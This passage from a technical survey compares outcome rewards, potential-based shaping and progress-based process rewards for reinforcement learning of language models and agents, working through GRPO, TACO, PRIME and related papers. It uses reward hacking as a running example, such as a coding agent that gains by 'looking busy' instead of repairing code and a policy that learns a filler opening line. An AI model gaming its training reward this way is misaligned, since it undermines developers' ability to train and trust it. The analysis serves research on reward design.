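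For the coding agent, the gap between repair and looking busy is $0.6-0.2=0.4$. A flat bonus of 0.1 per step gives the busy route 0.3 more in bonuses than repair, which is less than the gap, so ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 0.2 gives the busy route 0.6 more, which exceeds the gap. Repair then collects 0.4 in bonuses, and the busy route collects 0.8 after its first step. The limit on the bonus for that first step is therefore $0.4+0.4-0.8=0$, and ADOPS would reduce it from 0.2 to just below zero. The busy route would then total slightly less than 1.0, and repair exactly 1.0.

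This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns rewards that must be safe in every environment. ADOPS uses the value of each action in the particular environment. An agent that already knew those values would need no shaping, so in practice the method relies on the critics' estimates. Its guarantee also assumes that training settles on stable policies. Before the agent has seen any outcome reward, the estimated gaps between action values are a poor guide to the real ones.

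Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus has a known side effect called "dancing with skulls", where the agent seeks out danger because risky situations keep producing novelty. Earlier methods from the same group add the bonuses during an episode and subtract them later, in some versions all at once on the last step. ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus in this game, but neither these earlier methods nor PIES did. The result comes from one game, but it weakens the case for the strict view, because the methods with the classical guarantee learned no better than the plain bonus, which lacks it.

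### Language models and the 2026 papers

Potential-based shaping appeals to people who want to use a language model as a judge, because a wrong potential is supposed to do no lasting damage. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this property to train simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model looks at pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a second model learns a potential from these choices. Müller and Kudenko reason that wrong labels will slow learning but not make the learned policy wrong, so a small model is good enough as the judge. They follow the conditions for potential-based shaping closely by setting terminal potentials to zero, keeping the others below the goal reward, and recomputing stored rewards whenever the potential changes. The only remaining problem is the moving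 target that Bahrpeyma describes.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make a similar claim in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. In their design, a language model divides a task into subgoals, such as fetching a key and unlocking a door, and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. A separately trained policy carries out the actions. Hounwanou et al. use the score as a potential $\Phi(s,g)$, where $g$ is the subgoal, and conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. They acknowledge that bad scores can slow learning without limit.

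The construction has two gaps, however. The first is that the shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$, uses the old subgoal in both places. When the agent finishes a subgoal, that step adds the old subgoal's score, perhaps 1, but the next step subtracts the new subgoal's score, perhaps 0.2. The remaining 0.8 never cancels, and the agent's actions determine how often it collects such a remainder. Using the new subgoal in the $\gamma\Phi(s',g)$ term would close this gap.

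The other gap concerns terminal states. Hounwanou and colleagues check their result on a task with three states, in which moving forward twice earns 1 and ends the attempt, while each step spent staying put earns −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is worth 0.90. They report that a constant potential of 1 lowers this to 0.71. A terminal potential of zero would have lowered it to $0.90-1=-0.10$, so the final state must have kept its potential and contributed $0.9^2=0.81$. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but the proof doesn't cover terminal states with nonzero potential. If the final state had a potential of −20, finishing would lose 16.2, and the agent would do better to stay put forever for a discounted total of −1.

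There is no evidence yet on how the method affects learning, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their training run. Scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors would have taken weeks.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make more careful claims. *TACO* trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To judge whether a tool call helped, the trainer makes the model give a short answer just before the call and another after it. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The difference $\Delta$ between the two scores measures the value of the call. The trainer normalises $\Delta$ across the group, as GRPO does with outcomes, and adds it as a second training signal with a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

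In an appendix, Feng and colleagues present $\Delta$ as a potential difference with $\gamma=1$ and cite the 1999 theorem. They call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because GRPO's normalisation replaces the step-by-step reward that the theorem assumes, and because a short forced answer only approximates the value of a state.

TACO also departs from the theorem in other ways. It rewards a single change in potential and never subtracts the final potential, so the total depends on what the agent did. It also switches this signal off when $\Delta$ is negative, leaving the final-answer signal to penalise harmful calls. Suppose that all eight attempts in a group use the tool and end with the right answer, but four had it wrong before the call and four already had it right. All eight get the same outcome reward. The values of $\Delta$ are 2 and 0, so after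 normalisation the first four get +1 and the others −1. This discourages needless tool calls, as Feng and colleagues intend, but the signal covers the whole attempt, so it also penalises the correct reasoning before the call. A complete potential-based reward would have rewarded the early correct answer, then cancelled all the intermediate rewards at the end.

Even so, taking the difference seems to help. TACO averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of the similar tool-using models. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the average on a subset of five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. Rewarding the sum gave the model an incentive to write its answer early, which raised both scores. Its training accuracy rose quickly but ended below plain GRPO's. Taking the difference removes this incentive because the early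 answer's effect on the two scores cancels out. This benefit doesn't depend on policy invariance, and TACO gets it without meeting the theorem's conditions.

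## The view that the final outcome is reward enough

A designer who adds no intermediate reward doesn't have to choose a potential, get the final deduction right or worry about biasing the objective. If the outcome check is sound, the policy that scores best in training is also the most likely to succeed. Advocates of outcome rewards therefore prefer tasks with a reliable *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs a set of tests. A learned judge has weak spots that a policy can find by trial and error, while a rule that compares two numbers has very few. On this view, steps still deserve different amounts of credit, but advantage estimation can derive those amounts from the outcomes.

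### DeepSeek-R1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model. A precursor, R1-Zero, was trained through GRPO with rule-based rewards for a correct answer and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that if a model assigns the reward instead, the policy becomes more likely to find shortcuts as training goes on.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the team tried PRMs early on and then dropped them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. Defining a step is less of a problem for an agent, because each command is a natural step. The reward hacking argument also applies to learned models that score whole answers, but not to a program that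 checks an equation halfway through a solution.

DeepSeek also used rewards other than the final outcome when training R1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the last training stage, which began once the reasoning skills were in place, covered general tasks and added learned preference rewards. The team also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance. They knowingly accepted this small bias in the objective.

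Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. An answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy. They set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and its errors could not bias the update.

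The training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with $\lambda = 1$, but rose slowly and fluctuated with $\lambda = 0.95$. The length of the responses is a likely reason. At 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so nearly all the feedback for that token comes from the critic.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 92.2% on MATH500. Training the same starting model with R1-Zero's method had given 47.0% and 91.6%, in about ten times as many steps. The score differences are small, and the step count is a poor guide to compute because a training step can contain any number of attempts.

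Hu and colleagues call their simple reward "not only sufficient but optimal". Their results support the claim that it is sufficient, but not that it is optimal, because they report no comparison with a process reward. They compare only different values of $\lambda$, datasets and sampling methods. They also made their data better suited to the simple reward by removing proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their verifier could not check well, and problems that a model never solved in a preliminary test.

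Sullivan and Koller (2026) write in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that learned process reward models remain uncommon in reinforcement learning for language models. They attribute this to the cost of labelling steps and the risk of reward hacking, and note that GRPO has spread to tool use and many other applications.

### Does a learner need more data without step rewards?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a condition on the data, having only one number per attempt is a limited disadvantage, even though it seems much less informative than a number per step. They compare two versions of a fixed collection of attempts made by some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, one with the reward for every step and the other with only the total for each attempt.

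Their method for the second version is simple. From a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate step-reward functions, the learner picks the function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

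The left side is the error in the policy's expected total reward when the learner uses $\hat r$. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The class $\mathcal R$ must contain the true reward function. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ to reach some state and take some action there.

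Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Those factors can be large. If attempts are ten times as long, the bound requires a thousand times as many attempts to guarantee the same error.

Surprisingly, totals can reveal something about individual steps, even though an overestimate early in an attempt could cancel an underestimate later. The proof relies on attempts that pass through the same state. Suppose that two openings lead to a state and two endings follow from it. The fitted rewards are wrong by $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the openings and by $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the endings. If all four combinations have a total error near zero, then $a_1$ must be close to $a_2$ and $b_1$ close to $b_2$. The remaining errors are therefore about the same for every route through that state, and the opening's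 error cancels the ending's for any other policy that follows these routes.

The coverage condition also depends on different attempts passing through the same states. For example, an agent might choose between two tools ten times, with a state that records only how many choices it has made. If the data come from random choices, a policy that always picks the first tool is twice as likely as $\pi_{\text{off}}$ to take that action at each step, so $C = 2$, but it is $2^{10} = 1024$ times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Older analyses of outcome data depended on the ratio for the whole sequence, which the theorem replaces with $C$.

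This improvement mostly disappears for a language model. The model's state contains everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and $C$ rises to 1024 in the example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of token-level training. Learning from step rewards requires the same coverage in the worst case, so the two kinds of data remain comparable, but the guarantee for both may be too weak to use. The theorem also assumes that the data are fixed in advance, while GRPO and PPO keep collecting new attempts.

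The theorem also does not consider the value of judging whether each step was sensible, which would provide extra information. Its step rewards are shares of the total. For a coding agent on the busy route, they would be four zeros followed by the test result, so they would add no information to the outcome data.

The paper's second main result does bear on such signals. Take any policy $\mu$ and reward each step with its advantage under $\mu$. For attempts by another policy $\pi$, with $\gamma = 1$, the values of the intermediate states cancel just as potentials do, and the expected total is

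$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the optimal policies stay the same. If $\mu$ chooses between the coding agent's two routes with equal probability, repair earns 0.2 on average and looking busy earns −0.2. Each value is the route's success rate minus 0.4.

Using $Q^\mu$ as the reward gives no such guarantee, because the terms don't cancel. Repair would earn 0.6 on each of its two steps, or 1.2 in total. The busy route would earn 0.2 per step, so stretching it to seven steps would earn 1.4. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximises the Q-rewards falls at least a third of a point short of the best outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

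So a designer can build a sound process reward from outcomes alone, without human labels for the steps. But estimating $A^\mu$ requires completing many attempts from intermediate states, and the benefit may not justify the compute.

### The step-level credit inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO already contains a process reward of this general kind. Four invented attempts at a coding task illustrate their argument. Attempts 1, 2 and 3 begin by reading the error log. Attempts 1 and 2 then open the same file but write different patches, while attempt 3 reruns the tests and gives up. Attempt 4 starts by searching the code. Attempts 1 and 4 succeed, so the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

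In attempts 1, 2 and 3 the policy wrote the same tokens in the same context when it chose to read the log. The score vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for that step is therefore identical in all three, and the update simply adds up their advantages, $1-1-1=-1$. In general, if a set $S$ of attempts is identical up to and including a step, then

$$\sum_{i\in S} A_i = |S|\cdot\frac{\operatorname{mean}(R_S)-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

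where $R_S$ denotes the rewards of the attempts in $S$ and $|S|$ is their number. The fraction is the advantage of a step whose process reward is the average outcome of all the attempts that share it. That average estimates the chance of success after the step, in the same way as finishing a partial solution several times.

| Step | Attempts that share it | Mean outcome | Step advantage | Total weight in GRPO |
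|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Open the file | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First patch | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second patch | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rerun tests, give up | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| All of attempt 4 | 4 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the trainer makes one update per batch. Sullivan and Koller then checked how often attempts overlap in practice. With groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some overlap, and with groups of 36 all of them did. This criterion is easy to meet, since two attempts with the same opening words can be enough. The share of tokens in overlapping parts grew during training as the policy became more predictable.

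They identify the factor $|S|$ as the flaw. Attempt 1 succeeded, yet the update makes its first step less likely, and does so three times as strongly as it would if it used the step's advantage alone. When a step shared by many attempts has a positive advantage, the update over-reinforces it by the same factor, which discourages the policy from exploring alternatives. Their correction, $\lambda$-GRPO (the $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in GAE), divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. In the example, the weight on reading the log becomes −0.33.

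Whether this is a flaw is debatable. The policy gradient weights each step by how often the policy takes it, and $|S|$ supplies that weight. Dividing by $|S|$ removes it and so, in general, biases the estimator.

The correction may still help in practice. Across two small models, two training settings and five benchmarks, $\lambda$-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in one setting, average accuracy was 55.8% with the correction and 48.4% without it. But the model had scored 51.8% before this training, so plain GRPO lowered its accuracy and was a weak baseline for this comparison.

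### Uniform credit and silent groups

Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens share one advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, regard this uniform credit as GRPO's central weakness. Sullivan and Koller's proof does not remove the problem. If two agents reach the same file through differently worded commands, their prefixes differ by then, so GRPO cannot pool their results.

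Giving every step equal credit for the outcome adds noise to the policy update but does not bias it. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and each has one decisive step and 49 irrelevant ones. After the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.5, an irrelevant step gets +0.5 or −0.5 equally often, which averages to zero. But each attempt still adds 49 random terms to the update and only one informative term. Averaging over more attempts reduces this noise, but longer tasks need more attempts.

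Mishra and colleagues also claim that GRPO becomes biased when an agent receives rewards at several turns, because it credits each action with rewards that came before it. This does make the estimate of each action's advantage wrong. However, past rewards act as a valid baseline, so here too the harm is extra variance.

Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome are a more serious problem, because they give no signal. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. With 64 attempts, the number Hu and colleagues used, this falls to 53%. More attempts don't help if the policy never solves the prompt. When the success rate is 95%, every attempt succeeds in about two-thirds of groups of 8, so those groups give no signal either.

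Mishra and colleagues describe the effect as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. This is fair as long as such prompts exist. When a task is too hard for the policy, the only remedies under the outcome view are easier tasks or a stronger starting model, whereas a process reward can still distinguish between failures.

### Are the advantages of small groups biased?

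Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They look only at groups with mixed outcomes, the ones that produce an update, and prove that the average advantage there is too low on hard prompts (those with a success rate $p$ below one half) and too high on easy ones. Correct answers to hard prompts are therefore rewarded too little, and wrong answers to easy prompts are penalized too little.

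Suppose a prompt has a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and is sampled in groups of four, with advantages centred on the group mean but not divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer should get an advantage of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and a wrong one −0.1. But a mixed group has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.25 and every advantage in it is too low. On average, a correct answer in a mixed group gets 0.68 and a wrong one −0.28.

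The errors do not turn the update in the wrong direction. In about 66% of these groups, every answer is wrong and gets an advantage of zero. With those groups included, the average advantage is 0.675 for a correct answer and −0.075 for a wrong one, exactly three-quarters of the true values. This shrinkage is harmless and comes from including an attempt's own reward in the mean. The paper itself states that there is no bias on average when all groups are counted.

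For any one prompt, this conclusion still holds if the silent groups are discarded. They contribute nothing to the update, so leaving them out of the average changes only the size of the update. Discarding them can still affect how much weight hard prompts get relative to easy ones. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from a method that gives hard prompts more weight. That is a reason to reconsider the weights, but it is not evidence that outcome rewards mislead the policy about which answers are better.

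### Recovering from mistakes instead of avoiding them

The most informative evidence on what outcome rewards teach an agent comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared its individual actions with those of the original model in the same states. In FrozenLake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling through the ice, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn coding task, they scored each step by the share of unit tests its code passed.

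The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of coding states. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, it chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of coding states. After these errors, the trained model finished 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9%.

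The model needs many turns to use this skill. With the full allowance of 70 turns in FrozenLake, the trained model solved 72.4% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the original model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 28.7% and the original 30.3%. During training on the coding task, the outcome reward rose by 0.33 while the average step score fell by 0.10. The coding step score is a heuristic, since a useful diagnostic step may pass no tests, but the exact FrozenLake values show the same pattern.

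All of this is consistent with GRPO optimising its objective. An outcome reward gives the same score to a clean solution as to one that makes and repairs three mistakes, so long as both finish in time. It also rewards correct answers reached through faulty steps. If mistakes are expensive or irreversible, as in a payment system, they matter even when the final answer is correct, and the outcome reward doesn't count them.

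Step-level feedback can help when turns are scarce. In FrozenLake, process rewards based on the exact action values made performance much steadier in that setting. Such values are rarely available elsewhere. On a tool-use benchmark without them, PPO and a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps did about as well as plain GRPO when turns were scarce, even though both assign credit more finely.

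BudgetMix, by Zhu and colleagues, is another remedy that adds no process reward. It draws a different turn limit for each group of attempts and tells the model that limit. An attempt that runs out of turns gets zero, so under a tight limit, an early mistake can leave the agent with no reward. FrozenLake success rose from 28.7% to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns, and from 72.4% to 73.5% with all of them. In the coding task, the average step score no longer fell during training.

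## The view that a step's reward should measure progress

A policy learns nothing from an outcome reward on a prompt it never solves, and a heuristic step score can teach it the wrong thing. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a step reward meant to avoid both problems. A step earns reward if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed and loses reward if it lowers it, whether or not the step looks correct. Setlur and colleagues think that lines shouldn't be graded for correctness, because a model may need to write a trivial, repetitive or even wrong one on the way to an answer.

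The probability of success depends on which policy finishes the attempt. Setlur and colleagues call that policy the *prover*, $\mu$, and the policy in training the *base policy*, $\pi$. The progress made by a step is its advantage under the prover:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a learned model that predicts this number.

### A good step or a good position

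Earlier automatic labels measured how promising a partial solution was rather than how much progress a step made. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Wang and colleagues sampled several continuations of a partial solution and estimated how often they reached the right answer. Suppose that 6 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 5 of 8 succeed after it. The step's value label is 5/8, or 0.625, which looks good, but the change in value is −0.125 because the step made success less likely.

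Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference with beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best. One partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success and another has 0.30. The best step from the stronger one raises its chance to 0.70, and another step lowers it to 0.55. A step from the weaker one raises its chance to 0.50. If the program keeps two, ranking by value selects 0.70 and 0.55 and drops the step that most increased the chance of success. Adding half of each step's change to its value gives the harmful step a score of 0.525 and the step from the weaker solution 0.60, so the program keeps the latter.

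This choice is debatable, since 0.55 is still a better chance than 0.50. The argument for keeping the weaker solution is that it preserves diversity, because a beam filled with descendants of one partial solution contains no alternative if that approach fails.

The value label and the progress label for a step differ by $V^\mu(s)$, which is the same for every action in the state. If the trainer uses the label only as credit for that step, $V^\mu(s)$ is a baseline and the expected update is the same with either label, but the noise can differ greatly. When Setlur and colleagues trained on a strong prover's values, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never stopped doing so during training. A strong prover can solve the problem with or without that line, so the line has a value near 1 but makes no progress. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to variance,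 which the progress label reduces.

### Summing progress forward or crediting one step

A trainer can use a progress reward in two ways, and they have different effects on the policy. One is to add it to the reward and sum it over the rest of the attempt. With $\gamma = 1$, the progress of a step is, on average, the one-step error of a critic that predicts $V^\mu$:

$$r_t + V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t).$$

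The total progress over an attempt averages $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$ by the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), as in Jia and colleagues' result on advantages as rewards. With a weight of $\alpha$ on progress, the training objective becomes $(1+\alpha)J(\pi) - \alpha J(\mu)$. The best policy is therefore the same for any prover, however bad. The gradient is $(1+\alpha)\nabla J$, so adding progress doesn't change the direction of the expected update. From step $t$ onward, the summed progress is the outcome minus $V^\mu(s_t)$, so the prover's value acts as a baseline, and a good prover can only reduce the noise.

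Setlur and colleagues use progress in the other way, as direct credit for a single step. The coefficient on the score $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

which includes the progress of this step but not of later ones. Their objective treats the distribution of visited states as fixed, so the update ignores how an action affects the progress that later steps can make. The added term is the same as a GAE estimate with $\lambda = 0$ and the prover's value function as the critic.

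To see when this is biased, let $e(s) = V^\mu(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error. Then

$$A^\mu(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[e(s')\mid s,a] - e(s).$$

The last term is a baseline and has no effect on average. The middle term is harmless if the expected error at the next state is the same for every action. Otherwise, it generally biases the update toward states where the prover does unusually well compared with the base policy.

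Progress measured under a prover can favor the step from which the coding agent succeeds less often. The agent's success rate is 0.6 after it starts a repair and 0.2 after it starts looking busy. Suppose a prover's success rate is 0.7 from the repair state and 0.8 from the busy state, because it makes better use of the files the agent opened there. If the prover is equally likely to take either step, its value at the start is 0.75. Starting a repair therefore makes progress of −0.05, and starting to look busy makes progress of +0.05.

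Summed over the whole attempt, progress averages $0.6-0.75=-0.15$ for repair and $0.2-0.75=-0.55$ for looking busy, which gives the correct gap of 0.4. As direct credit, however, progress favours looking busy by 0.1, and an $\alpha$ above 4 makes this outweigh the 0.4 difference in $Q^\pi$. Setlur and colleagues trained one model with $\alpha = 5$ and another with $\alpha = 3$.

Yet the departure from $\nabla J$ also makes the method useful. Suppose a policy sometimes finds the right opening but never finishes the solution, so its outcome reward is always zero. Summed progress adds nothing to the gradient on average, because from any step onward it equals $-V^\mu(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the action taken at that step. Direct credit still reinforces the right opening if the prover can finish from there. If the policy later learns to finish too, the bias will have helped it explore.

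### Choosing a prover

Using the base policy itself as the prover adds nothing new, because adding the policy's own advantage only multiplies the expected update by $1+\alpha$. A more accurate estimate of that advantage can still reduce noise, and a method called VinePPO relies on this.

A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost anywhere and gives every step a progress near zero. A very weak prover fails from almost anywhere, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers in between, and a convenient source is *best-of-K*, a policy that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best one. If a judge always recognises a correct answer, the chance of success from a partial solution rises from $Q^\pi$ to

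$$1-(1-Q^\pi)^K.$$

If two steps lead to success rates of 0.02 and 0.01, $K=4$ raises these to 0.078 and 0.039, which makes the gap between them almost four times as large. For the coding agent's rates of 0.6 and 0.2, $K=32$ raises both above 0.999 and almost eliminates the gap. A large $K$ therefore helps on hard problems but hurts on easy ones.

Setlur and colleagues give a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. In the 2025 conference version, Setlur and colleagues state it as

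$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V^{\pi_{t+1}}(s)-V^{\pi_t}(s)\big] \;\ge\; C\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\!\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\!\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a small learning rate, $C$ is a positive constant and $\rho$ is a distribution over states. The result assumes exact values, $\alpha=1$ and a separate set of parameters for every state. The variance measures how clearly the prover distinguishes between the actions that the base policy takes. The average product measures whether the two policies agree about which actions are good. A useful prover should therefore distinguish between actions without disagreeing too much with the base policy, but it doesn't have to be stronger than the base policy.

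The bound cannot be right as stated, though. Suppose that the coding agent chooses between repair and looking busy with equal probability, and that its behavior after the first step is nearly fixed. A contrarian prover succeeds 10% of the time after repair and 90% after looking busy, with a value of 0.5 at the start. Its advantages are −0.4 and +0.4, while the agent's are +0.2 and −0.2. The prover's advantages have a variance of 0.16, and their average product with the agent's is −0.08, so the bound implies an improvement. But the credit is $0.6-0.4=0.2$ for repair and $0.2+0.4=0.6$ for looking busy, so the update favors looking busy and lowers the success rate. The error seems to come from the proof in the 2024 version, where a term changes sign between two lines.

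A direct calculation shows what the prover contributes. For a small update, the improvement from the choice at a single state is approximately

$$\eta\Big(\operatorname{Var}\big(A^{\pi}\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\big]\Big).$$

The variance here is of the base policy's advantages, so the prover affects only the product. That product is large when both policies separate the actions clearly and agree on which are better. Setlur and colleagues' two conditions still matter, but they multiply instead of adding, so strong separation cannot make up for disagreement. Best-of-$K$ provers meet the agreement condition because they rank the actions in each state as the base policy does, since $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$ rises with $Q^\pi$.

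If the base policy has no chance of success whichever action it takes, the product is also zero. No prover can then raise the success rate in one update, and any benefit has to come later, once the policy can succeed from the better positions.

### Experiments with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task with nearly exact values, which rules out errors from a learned verifier. A small network had to produce ten tokens that contained a hidden sequence of five, and it earned a reward only for the complete sequence. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training iterations with a prover of medium strength, but needed more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were much weaker or stronger gave no benefit.

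For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. To train the verifiers, they collected more than 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy and sampled about 20 continuations from each to estimate its value. Beam search with $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$ was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model, which is trained to score whole answers. Best-of-4 was a better prover for the 2-billion-parameter model than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a prover based on the 9-billion-parameter model worked better than one based on the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

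They also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, using progress as direct credit. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached the outcome-only accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations, not counting the continuations used to train the verifier. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the policies in training soon outperformed. Most weights between 0.5 and 6 helped to some degree, so the bias of direct credit does not seem to have been a serious problem here.

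The policy trained with progress rewards also solved a wider range of problems. Setlur and colleagues selected problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 256 attempts, and this policy solved substantially more of them than the outcome-only policy did. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-only policy solved fewer problems than the model did before reinforcement learning. These results fit the claim that progress rewards help with exploration, although the experiments cover only small models on a single subject, with responses of at most 512 tokens.

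### Measuring progress with a ratio of probabilities

Sampling 20 continuations from every partial solution is expensive. A cheaper measure of progress comes from comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. The theory starts from an objective common in language-model training, in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty for an action is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. As Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for this objective satisfies

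$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include future penalties as well as future rewards. The right side is an advantage. A trained model that gives an action more probability than the reference does has, in effect, recorded that the action is better than usual.

When a model writes text without using tools, the next state is just the old text plus the new token. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end, the ratio for a token is then the change in

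$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

The reference policy therefore acts as the prover. The exponential gives extra weight to the policy's best continuations, and this extra weight grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so the reference policy is judged somewhat like a best-of-$K$ policy.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this ratio to train a reward model without any step labels. In their method, PRIME, a language model $\pi_\phi$ scores a whole response $y$ by

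$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The trainer adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until this score predicts the log-odds that the response is correct, using only final outcomes as labels. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the score splits into one term per token. These terms are the *implicit process rewards*.

PRIME computes the process and outcome returns separately and then adds them. In outline, the advantage of token $t$ is

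$$A_t = \Big[\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{s-t}r_\phi(y_s) - b_{\text{process}}\Big] + \Big[r_{\text{outcome}}(y) - b_{\text{outcome}}\Big],$$

where each $b$ is a baseline, such as the average over the other responses to the same prompt. The process rewards are therefore summed forward. With $\gamma=1$, the sum from token $t$ onward is the score of the whole response minus the score of the text before $t$, and the text before $t$ does not depend on the token being judged. So the token-level detail again acts as a baseline. What PRIME adds to the objective is the reward model's score for the complete response, in log-odds.

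This can change which policy is best, even if the reward model's predictions are accurate. Suppose half of the responses from one approach have a 99.9% chance of being correct and the other half have a 10% chance. Their average success rate is about 55%, and their average log-odds is about 2.4. A second approach always has an 80% chance, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. The first approach therefore earns about 1.0 more in process reward and about 0.25 less in outcome reward, so if the two rewards are weighted equally, it gets the higher total despite being correct less often.

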